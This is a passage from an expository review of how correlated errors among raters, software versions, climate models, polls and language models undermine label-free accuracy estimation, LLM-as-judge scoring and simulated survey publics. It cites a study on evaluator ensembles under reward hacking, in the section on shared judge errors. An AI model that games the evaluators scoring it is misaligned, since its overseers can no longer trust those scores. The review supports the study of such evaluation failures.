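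A third rater resolves the ambiguity if all three err independently. Write v for a rater's validity, 1 − 2e, as above. Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, use a general formula for the covariance between two conditionally independent raters. In the evenly split, symmetric case, it reduces to a simple rule: the correlation between two raters' answers is the product of their validities. Three raters, A, B and C, provide three correlations for three unknowns, so

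v_A² = (r_AB × r_AC) / r_BC,

where r_AB is the correlation between A's answers and B's.

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives correlations of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then v_A² is 0.64, so v_A is 0.8 and A is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. The formula gives only the square of v, so the observer must also assume that the raters are better than chance. Three raters who were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree at the same rates.

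### The Dawid-Skene method

The best-known method for estimating accuracy without an answer key comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were interested in patient records, where several doctors may write down different answers from the same patient and nobody knows the true one. Their method handles any number of labels and lets each rater have different error rates for different true answers. It alternates between guessing the answers and grading the raters:

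1. Make a provisional guess about each item, for example by giving each label a probability equal to its share of the votes.
2. Treat these guesses as if they were the answer key. Estimate how common each true label is, and how often each rater gives each label when a particular label is true.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability of every label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.

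Raters who often agree with the current consensus get lower estimated error rates, so their votes count more in the next one.

Passonneau and Carpenter work through step 3 for one item. Label 1 is true for 20% of items and label 2 for 80%. Two raters choose label 1 and a third chooses label 2. If label 1 is true, the three raters give these answers with probabilities 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1. If label 2 is true, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.8. Multiplying each set of probabilities together, and then by the label's frequency, gives 0.00975 for label 1 and 0.0768 for label 2. The probability of label 2 is therefore 89%, even though two of the three raters chose label 1, because label 1 is rare and both of those raters often choose it by mistake.

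The multiplication is valid only if the raters are conditionally independent. If the second rater had copied the first, the method would count one opinion twice. The error rates in step 2 would also be wrong, because the method attributes all agreement beyond chance to the raters' accuracy.

The three-rater formula can rank the best rater last when the other two share mistakes. Suppose A and B are each 70% accurate and their errors correlate at 0.8, while C is 90% accurate and errs independently of both. A and B agree on 91.6% of questions, and each agrees with C on only 66%. The formula then estimates accuracy at 95.6% for A and B and 67.5% for C. It underrates C because C often disagrees with two raters who usually agree with each other.

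The observer could not tell from the answers that the estimates were wrong. In the symmetric case, the three pairwise correlations between the raters' answers determine how often every combination of answers occurs, so the wrong estimates fit the data perfectly. If all three raters were 70% accurate and every pair of errors correlated at 0.8, they would produce exactly the same distribution of answers as three independent raters who were each 95.6% accurate.

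Gorbett and colleagues ran into the same problem when they applied the Dawid-Skene method to language models that judged whether claims were true. They used the lower of two models' estimated error rates as a ceiling on how often both would accept the same false claim. In the models' text answers about film reviews, the actual rate exceeded this ceiling for 51 of 78 pairs. It also did so for 39 of 105 pairs on a test of whether one text implies another. The method helped little with Kohli's judges, described in the previous section, for a similar reason.

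### Raters with hidden teachers

Jaffe and colleagues tried to repair the method by modelling the dependence. They assumed that raters fall into groups, each with its own hidden source of information. A rater learns about the truth only through the group's source and makes independent mistakes in following it. Raters in the same group can therefore share errors, while raters in different groups are conditionally independent given the truth.

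With at least four raters, the answers can reveal some groups that share errors. If raters A, B, C and D are all conditionally independent, the products r_AB × r_CD, r_AC × r_BD and r_AD × r_BC must be equal, because each is the product of all four validities. If we add to the last example a rater D who is 80% accurate and independent of the others, the first product is 0.40 and the other two are 0.077. Either A and B or C and D must therefore share errors, and comparisons with further raters would show which. Jaffe and colleagues add up such mismatches for every pair and use the totals to sort raters into groups. They then apply a method for independent raters twice, once within each group to estimate its teacher's answers and once across the teachers.

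They tested this on three datasets of answers from programs that look for cancer mutations in DNA. The programs came from laboratories around the world, and one dataset covered 124 of them. A simple majority vote had error rates of 2.8%, 4.0% and 4.3% on the three datasets, averaged over cases with and without a mutation. A standard method that assumes independence had error rates of 1.7%, 2.8% and 2.3%, and modelling the groups lowered these to 1.6%, 2.3% and 1.8%. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) sets out the same model for classifiers in particle physics.

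The model assumes that the raters' teachers, rather than the raters themselves, err independently of one another. It can identify a group that shares errors only by comparing it with raters outside the group. If there are only two teachers, the ambiguity that arises with two raters applies to the teachers instead.

If the raters all depend on a single teacher, their answers can't be used to tell the teacher from the truth. Jaffe and colleagues note that a model with a single teacher who is always right is identical to Dawid and Skene's. In Dietrich and List's jury, the evidence in court is the only teacher. If the evidence misleads in 20% of trials and each juror reads it correctly 80% of the time, the method would estimate each juror's accuracy at 80%, when it is actually 68%. A set of language models that all learned about lift schemes from the same few reports would present the same problem.

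### Errors common to every judge

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of this result for judges who give numerical scores. If three judges score a proposal 7, 8 and 9, its real quality might be 8, with errors of −1, 0 and +1, or 5, with errors of +2, +3 and +4. The proof covers any number of proposals. Adding any amount to a proposal's real quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error on it leaves the scores unchanged, and the amount can differ between proposals. No statistic calculated from the scores alone can therefore distinguish between these possibilities.

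Disagreement measures only the part of the error that differs between judges. If each error is the sum of a shared part and an independent individual part, then for k judges

expected disagreement = (1 − 1/k) × (variance of the individual part),

variance of the panel's average error = (variance of the shared part) + (variance of the individual part)/k.

A panel that disagrees more can be much more accurate. Five judges with a shared error variance of 100 and an individual error variance of 4 have an expected disagreement of 3.2, and their average has an error variance of 100.8. If the shared variance is 0 and the individual variance is 100, expected disagreement rises to 80, but the error variance of the average falls to 20. *Wrong Together* (2026) finds that 58% of the error variance of a set of survey simulators is shared between them.

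Shared error matters more when someone uses the scores to choose among many options. Afrin and Shihab show that, if errors follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of K options is overrated on average by at most √(2 ln K) standard deviations of the panel's average error, apart from any constant bias. For 32 options, that is about 2.6 standard deviations. The average error of the 10,000 simulated residents in the previous section had a standard deviation of 4.5 points. If the council had them rate 32 drafts of the lift scheme and chose the most popular, that draft's rating could be up to about 12 points too high on average. Adding judges would reduce only the individual part of this error.

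To measure a shared error, an analyst needs an outside measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. One imperfect anchor is not enough, because comparing every judge with it adds the anchor's mistakes to every judge's apparent error, and these cannot be told apart from an error the judges share. With two anchors, the analyst can calculate the judges' apparent errors against each one separately and take the covariance between the two sets, so that the anchors' mistakes average out.

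This requires the anchors' errors to be independent of each other and of the judges' errors. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a separate judge, rather than two similar language models. When they used two models from different families as anchors, the models' rankings of answers had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests. Even with an exact check on the mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab's guarantee was too loose to be useful with 80 pairs of answers, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

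### Catching shared errors through contradictions

Logic can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give language models pairs of claims, exactly one of which is true. For example, one claim might be that 61 is smaller than 72, and the other that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims has accepted the false one, so if two models each accept both, they have made the same error. An observer can tell this without knowing any arithmetic.

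False agreement, the rate at which two models both accept a false claim, is at least as high as the share of pairs in which they both accept the true claim as well as the false one. Gorbett and colleagues call this share the consistency floor. In their illustration, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so false agreement is 10% and the floor is 6%.

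The floor cannot detect consistent mistakes. If the correct answer is "smaller", a model that accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" is wrong both times but doesn't contradict itself. When two models do this together, their answers look the same as if both were right. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip, and prove that without further assumptions, no label-free method can certify more shared errors than the floor does. The lowest maximum such a method can guarantee is the rate at which both models accept the same claim, true or false. That rate is usually far too high to be useful. Its median for the models' text answers is between 71% and 94%, depending on the dataset.

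The study covered 15 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five datasets: Geometry of Truth (simple factual statements), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), RTE (pairs of texts where one may imply the other) and IMDB (film reviews). The pairs of models and datasets gave 498 comparisons. All the datasets except TruthfulQA could supply contradictory claims for the floor.

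Gorbett and colleagues obtained each model's verdict both from how likely "Yes" was as its next word and from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The table shows the percentage of false agreement that the floor caught, then the percentage that consisted of shared flips. In the remaining cases, one model contradicted itself and the other flipped.

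| Caught / shared flips | Text answers | Text answers, adjusted | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry of Truth | 98 / 0 | 78 / 1 | 77 / 1 |
| BoolQ | 74 / 5 | 33 / 29 | 5 / 73 |
| RTE | 71 / 4 | 30 / 27 | 21 / 47 |
| IMDB | 85 / 1 | 45 / 17 | 34 / 26 |

The first column makes the floor look more effective than it is, because the models answered yes too readily and so often accepted both claims. For the second column, Gorbett and colleagues raised the threshold for a yes until each model accepted as many claims as its probe did. The floor then accounted for less than half of the false agreement on three of the four datasets. It accounted for the least among the probes, which had learned from both claims in each pair and so tended to answer consistently even when wrong. A low floor may therefore mean that two models share few errors, or only that they rarely contradict themselves.

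Shared errors were common on BoolQ, RTE and IMDB. With the adjusted text answers, 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted was false, depending on the dataset and the adjustment, while the floor was only 2% to 11%. On Geometry of Truth, less than 3% was false.

Across all five datasets, pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of false claims when Gorbett and colleagues used adjusted text answers, and 9.1% when they used probes. By the joint-error formula, most of this drop came from the probes making fewer mistakes, which lowered the overlap expected from independent errors from 9.3% to 5.4%. The probes' mistakes were no more independent, and the extra overlap from correlation barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%.

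Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but barely changed false agreement. This was partly because two families had only one model each, and those models, which were less accurate than average, appeared only in cross-family pairs. Among the three families with several models, false agreement with one kind of probe was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With the other kind, it was 8.4% in both cases.

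Lower correlation helps little here because it affects only about half of false agreement. The rest would occur even if errors were independent. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so whether two models belonged to the same family was a poor predictor of how many errors they shared. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that many shared errors involve claims that are hard for every model, such as popular misconceptions, which would also mislead a model from another family.

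They also tried to pick out the false claims among those that both models accepted. A detector trained on the models' internal activity ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time with one kind of probe, but only 64% of the time on datasets it had not seen in training. Using both models' activity worked no better than using one model's. Ranking the claims by the more accurate kind of probe, which was trained only to tell true claims from false ones, raised the figure to 90%. A more accurate test of each claim was therefore more useful than a detector designed to find shared errors.

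## How often do separately built predictors make the same mistakes?

Predictors can make the same mistakes even if separate teams build them and never compare notes. Researchers have compared the answers of separately built computer programs, climate models, election polls and language models with the truth. In all four cases, the predictors shared far more error than independent ones would.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

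Some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program at once and act on the majority's output. Engineers call this N-version programming, and it depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million new tests and compared the outputs with those of a trusted program that had already been tested several million times.

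Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together, whereas independent errors at the same failure rates would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

One program from Virginia failed 323 tests and one from Irvine failed 936. If their errors had been independent, we would expect less than one shared failure, but the Irvine program failed all 323 tests that the Virginia program failed. This is the largest overlap possible given the two error rates, although the correlation ρ between their failures is only about 0.59. The two programs may still have given different wrong outputs, because Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of a program's 241 results was wrong.

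The programs shared mistakes because parts of the task were easy to get wrong. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, all of which were among the 231. The specification probably didn't cause the shared mistakes, since Knight and Leveson had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. A shared teacher probably didn't cause them either, since each common fault they had analysed involved programs from both universities. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the programmers gave very similar answers.

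Programmers who share a misunderstanding can write programs that fail on different cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which causes errors when a computer rounds its numbers. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight tests.

### Climate models and election polls

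Climate scientists often average the projections of many models, hoping that the models' errors will cancel. Pennell and Reichler (2010) compared 24 models with observations from 1979 to 1999. They mapped each model's errors for 35 quantities, such as rainfall and surface temperature, and measured how similar the maps were. By one of their measures, the 24 models together provided only about as much information as three or four models with independent errors.

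That measure counts distinct patterns of error, so it differs somewhat from n_eff. The average correlation between two models' error maps was roughly 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity, which would give an n_eff from about 4.3 down to 1.6.

Pennell and Reichler then removed the part of each map that matched the average error of all the models. The effective number of independent models was still only 7.5 to 9. Some models came from the same research centre or shared computer code, and nine such pairs had clearly similar errors. Yet removing six of these related models raised the effective number by less than 10%, so most of the similarity was spread across the whole collection. Pennell and Reichler think a likely reason is that modelling groups use similar resolutions, numerical methods and approximations, but they did not test this.

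Polls of the same election also miss in the same direction. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 American state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The polls' typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what their published margins of error implied. On average, polls of the same election shared an error of about 2 points, which averaging more polls would not remove.

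If these figures are typical, the shared part made up at least about a third of the squared error (2²/3.5²). All the polls of one election, however many there were, would then be worth no more than about three independent ones. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that polls share errors because pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups and use similar rules to decide who is likely to vote.

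### More than 350 language models

Kim and colleagues did the largest study of shared mistakes among language models. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, and the other, HELM, run by Stanford University. Both use questions from MMLU, a test that covers subjects from astronomy to law. The table shows how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, and how that rate varied with what the models had in common.

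| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| **Same wrong answer when both err** | **42%** | **60%** |
| Expected from random guessing | 13% | 33% |
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than random guesses would. Random guesses match less often on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while HELM's have four. Architecture means the basic design of the network. Each of the last three rows comes from a regression that holds the other listed factors fixed, so two accurate models tended to share wrong answers even if different companies built them.

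In a separate test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs themselves and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human one as the model's error. For two typical models from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65. Some of that correlation must come from the human ratings, because a human rating that is too high or too low shifts every model's apparent error in the same direction.

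More accurate models may make the same mistakes more often because the questions they still get wrong tend to have one very tempting wrong answer, rather than because the models are becoming more alike. Suppose a four-option test has 100 questions with such an answer, on which two models that are both wrong choose the same option 80% of the time, and 100 questions on which they do so a third of the time. Two weak models that fail on all 200 will match on 57% of them. Two stronger models that fail only on the tempting questions will match on 80%, even though they are no more alike on those questions than the weak models. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for such differences between wrong answers.

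Agreement between accurate models can be stronger evidence than agreement between weak ones, even when more of their joint mistakes match, because accurate models are both wrong less often. If two models err independently, each is wrong 30% of the time, and 60% of their joint mistakes match, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 3.9 in favor of the shared answer being correct. If each is wrong 10% of the time and 74% of their joint mistakes match, the ratio is 12.

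Shared mistakes distort scores when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used a model's answers as the answer key and found that the model overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same developer. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

Suppose a judge is 80% accurate and grades a model that is 60% accurate on four-option questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 8% of questions, and if a third of those wrong answers match, the judge will give the model a score of 51%. If both are wrong on 15% of questions and 60% of those wrong answers match, the score rises to 64%.

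Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About a fifth of the applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if every firm had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so shared error may not explain the whole gap.

### Similarity and capability

Accurate models agree often simply because they are right, so Goel and colleagues devised a measure of similarity that corrects for this. They call it CAPA. It uses the formula for Cohen's kappa, but its expected agreement depends on how accurate the two models are. If they have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and each question has m options,

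expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1).

CAPA adjusts for how often two models would match if they erred independently and chose at random among the wrong options. On four-option questions, that rate is 81% for two models that are 90% accurate and 41% for two that are 60% accurate. If the more accurate pair actually matches on 88% of questions and the less accurate pair on 62%, both have a CAPA of about 0.35. On yes-or-no questions, CAPA equals ρ when the two error rates are equal and each model gives a single definite answer.

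Goel and colleagues usually had the probability that a language model gave each option, as well as its top answer. They calculated observed agreement as the chance that two models would match if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. Two models that are split 51 to 49 and 49 to 51 between two options therefore count as similar, even though their top answers differ.

One study sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. On MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, two tests of varied and difficult questions, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

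Similarity also affected how the models judged each other. Nine models judged, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered 8,707 questions correctly. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model answered 51% correctly, compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

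Across nine judges, the correlation between the score a judge gave a model and the model's similarity to that judge averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because better models were more similar to the judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Proving that similarity caused the higher scores would require making a model less similar to a judge without making it worse, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

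### Newer models

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, but models released in 2026 also share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Manrique and colleagues do not say how high their 87% figure would be by chance. If it is the share of pairs that matched, random guessing would give 33%, as on HELM. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models guessing at random would give 67% on average, and a model that failed alone would give 100%. The figure therefore can't show that newer models share more mistakes than those in Kim and colleagues' study.

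A vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, although the vote did better than 11 of the 15 models and beat the models' average by about 10 points. Correlation still lowered the vote's accuracy substantially, since a majority would have been right at least 98% of the time if the models had kept their individual error rates but erred independently.

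In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Ding asked each model every question many times and took its most common answer to each.

| GPT-4.1 paired with | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
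| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

To estimate chance agreement, Ding kept each model's wrong answers but shuffled which questions they belonged to. The shuffling accounts for any habit of favouring or avoiding certain letters, such as GPT-4.1's tendency to avoid D. The agreement above chance is too large to be a likely accident for Haiku and Sonnet, but not for Opus (p = 0.07). Each pair shared at most 15 failures, so the percentages are very rough. When models shared a wrong answer, each usually gave it consistently, so asking one of them again would seldom have exposed the mistake.

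Forecasting questions are closer to what a council needs to know than exam questions are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 for the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. By the formula for n_eff, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent predictors. For comparison, the paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

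These correlations exaggerate how far the models share faulty beliefs. Suppose two forecasters correctly give a 50% chance of heads for each of many fair coin flips. Both forecasts are 0.5 too low when the coin lands heads and 0.5 too high when it lands tails, so their errors have a correlation of 1, though neither forecaster has made a mistake. Unpredictable events raise the correlation between any sensible forecasters' errors in the same way. The human figures come from other research, so comparing them with the models' figures is fair only if the events in both were about equally hard to predict.

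### Why do language models fail together?

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models fail on the same question separately from how often they then give the same wrong answer. When both models fail, their answers match 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Difficulty alone cannot explain this, because guesses on a merely hard question should scatter across the wrong options. One wrong option must attract many models, perhaps because it resembles the right one or because the models learned the same misconception.

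Researchers have tested difficulty more than any other cause. Goel and colleagues found models only slightly more similar on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty does not explain why similarity rises with capability. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained little of the shortfall in accuracy. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares how far models deviated from the expected responses on 62 tasks. Within one group, called ceiling models, these deviations had an average correlation of 0.90, which fell only to 0.84 after adjusting for how much models in general deviated on each task.

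None of these tests rules out difficulty as an explanation for the shared mistakes, because each measured difficulty as an average over people or over many models. That average may miss what is hard for the particular models being compared.

Faulty test items produce some apparent shared errors. Manrique and colleagues examined the ten questions that were hardest for their models. Two required a document that the models had not received, one depended on a court ruling issued after the models' training, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". All four models in Ding's comparison got the same six questions wrong. On one of these, they all chose D, but the answer key listed B and may be wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimation problems, described earlier, show that bad reference values can add a lot to a measured correlation. However, the Colombian benchmark had few obvious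 faults, and all 15 models failed on only five of its 305 questions.

The format of a test can also lead models to make the same mistakes. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as they would if the questions required the same knowledge and some models lacked it. Apart from differences in overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. It came mostly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it can't explain why nearly every pair in Kim and colleagues' data shared wrong answers. But Ali found little sign of the groups of questions that shared gaps in knowledge should produce.

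Researchers have only indirectly tested whether similar training methods lead to shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that the link between capability and similarity was stronger among models that had been through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. They also looked at models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual network design, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models' errors more diverse. On Hugging Face, models with the same architecture shared more wrong answers, but many models there are modified copies of another developer's model, so some of the apparent effect of architecture may come from shared ancestry. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity* reports that models are less likely to fail together when they are inferred to have been made in more different ways.

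Manrique and colleagues argue that shared answers reflect capability more than shared training, because the best models in their study clustered together regardless of who made them. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they grouped the models by raw agreement, which is high between any two accurate models. Opus and Gemini were right on 87% and 91% of the questions, so they had to agree on at least 77% even if they never made the same mistake. Checking whether their errors were also similar would require a measure like CAPA.

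Developers sometimes train a model on another model's output, which could pass on the other model's mistakes. This might explain some very close matches between different companies' models. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Separately developed models are very unlikely to match this closely, but these two could share a base model instead, and we can't tell from the answers alone which explanation is right. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to exclude models trained from one another, but this does not exclude copying between companies.

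Overlapping training text is perhaps the most natural explanation, but none of these studies tested it directly. Researchers could do so by training otherwise identical models, some on the same text and others on separate collections of text, and comparing how often the models in each group gave the same wrong answers. Comparing commercial models from different companies cannot replace that experiment, because their training text probably overlaps. Such overlap may be one reason why pairing models from different families did so little to reduce the false claims that both accepted in Gorbett and colleagues' tests.

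## How accurate are simulated publics, and which errors do they share?

Researchers can measure the accuracy of a simulated public by giving a language model questions from real surveys and comparing its answers with the published results. If they test several models, they can also check whether the models err in the same direction.

### Many personas or one estimate

A model can simulate a public by answering as one persona at a time, such as a retired widow, or it can directly estimate what percentage of the population would choose each answer.

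Personas do not clearly make the estimates more accurate, though they make the exercise look more like a survey. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the average of sixteen personas with a direct estimate, using three models. The average was slightly more accurate for one model and less accurate for the other two. In a test by the survey platform Prolific, demographic personas had three times the error of a direct estimate, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*.

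Adding more personas may not help much either. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that when the polling firm Verasight raised the number of personas from 500 to 5,000, the error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 percentage points. If the errors had been independent and unbiased, ten times as many personas would have cut the error by about two-thirds. Verasight earns money from surveys of real people, so it has an interest in such results, but a small effective sample size would produce the same pattern.

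### Worth in respondents

Bang and colleagues express a simulator's accuracy as a number of people. A simulator is worth r respondents if its predictions are, on average, as accurate as a survey of r randomly chosen members of the population.

The calculation needs two quantities. V measures how much individual answers vary. For one question, it is the sum of θ(1 − θ) over the answer options, where θ is the true share of people who choose an option. A random sample of n people has an expected squared error of V/n, added up over the options. G is the simulator's own squared error, added up in the same way. Setting G equal to V/r gives

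r = V / G.

Suppose 60% of residents support the lift scheme and 40% oppose it. Then V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48. If the simulator predicts 70% and 30%, each share is off by 0.1, so G is 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.02. Dividing V by G gives 24, which means the simulator is about as accurate as a random sample of 24 residents, which would also typically miss by about 10 points.

In practice, Bang and colleagues average V and G over many questions before dividing, so large misses count heavily. Suppose the simulator also predicts 52% on a question where residents split evenly. It would be worth 625 respondents on that question alone, but only 47 on the two questions together. Unlike effective sample size, worth also accounts for constant bias.

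Worth adds up when someone combines a simulator with a real survey. The best estimate counts the simulator as r extra people:

combined share = (n × survey share + r × simulated share) / (n + r).

On average, this estimate is as accurate as a survey of n + r people. If 100 real residents split evenly and a simulator worth 23 respondents predicts 62% support, the combined estimate is 52%. A council that counted 10,000 simulated residents as 10,000 people would get 61.9%, and the real residents' answers would barely affect the result.

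### Sixteen simulators are barely better than one

Bang and colleagues tested sixteen models from six developers on 961 questions from seven survey programmes, including the US General Social Survey, the European Social Survey and Afrobarometer. Each model estimated the share of a national population that chose each option, without searching the web. Many of the published answers may have appeared in the models' training text, so Bang and colleagues added 250 questions from polls that began in October or early November 2026, after all the models had finished training.

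| Worth in respondents | 961 older questions | 250 new poll questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same share for every option | 4 | 5 |
| Least accurate simulator | 6 | 7 |
| Most accurate simulator, Claude Fable 5.2 | 23 | 49 |
| **All sixteen combined** | **25** | **50** |
| All sixteen, if their errors were uncorrelated | 207 | 331 |

The best model's predictions were only as accurate as a very small poll. On a question with a 60–40 split, a poll of 23 people typically misses by about 10 points. On the older surveys, using another population's real answer to the same question as the prediction was as accurate as polling 10 people, and more accurate than any of the five small open models.

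The models scored higher on the new polls, but this doesn't rule out memorisation, because the new polls came mostly from the United States and western Europe, where every simulator did better. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 General Social Survey questions and at most 79 on any other programme, which suggests it had memorised some of the General Social Survey results. It was worth only 13 to 17 respondents on Afrobarometer, its Latin American counterpart Latinobarómetro, and GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions from many countries.

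Accuracy also varied widely between questions. On half of the older questions, Claude Fable 5.2 was at least as accurate as a poll of 59 respondents would be expected to be, but the worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of its squared error. The council cannot tell in advance whether a question about its lift scheme would fall in that tenth. It also wants the views of one city's residents, but Bang and colleagues tested national populations and large groups within them. Morris and colleagues found that Verasight's simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions.

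If the sixteen simulators' errors were uncorrelated, the simulators' combined worth would be the sum of their individual worths, 207. It was 25, even though Bang and colleagues chose the weights that worked best on those same questions. Adding a second model to a stronger one raised the stronger model's worth by a median of 2.7%. Running the same model twice and averaging the answers raised its worth by 1% to 3%.

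The gain is small because the weaker models mostly repeated the stronger models' errors and added some of their own. Bang and colleagues measure this with a ratio that is 0 if two models' errors are uncorrelated and 1 if the weaker model repeats all of the stronger one's error. The ratio was 0.80 across all pairs. They calculate from the pair with the least overlap that no weighted average of these models could be worth more than about 31 respondents on the older questions. Adding new models would not raise this limit unless they were more accurate or their errors overlapped less.

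The two best simulators also agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with the public. The average squared distance between their predictions was 0.011, while their distances from the real results were 0.028 and 0.031. On a yes-or-no question, those figures correspond to a gap of about 7 points between the models and misses of about 12 points each. The three distances imply an error correlation of

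ρ = (0.028 + 0.031 − 0.011) / (2√(0.028 × 0.031)) ≈ 0.81.

This ρ pools the errors on every answer option. If two simulators always overstate approval by 10 points, they also understate disapproval by 10 points, so even a constant shared bias raises ρ.

When the best simulator missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. If their errors were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, they would err in the same direction half the time. As with the human ratings of résumés, random error in the survey results makes the models look more alike. In a survey of 1,000 people, though, that error would account for only about 2% of the best model's squared error. Bang and colleagues suggest that the models draw on largely the same public record and so miss the same information. They did not test models that can search the web, which might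 find information the others lack.

### Why a real answer helps more than a second model

Shared errors make a second model nearly useless, but they can make real survey answers more useful, because an error measured on one question can help correct the prediction for another. Suppose a simulator predicts that 70% of residents support the lift scheme and 60% support a fee for repairing the stairs. A real survey finds that 48% support the repair fee. The simulator was 12 points too high on repairs, so it is probably too high on lifts as well. Subtracting the same 12 points from the lift prediction gives a corrected estimate of 58%.

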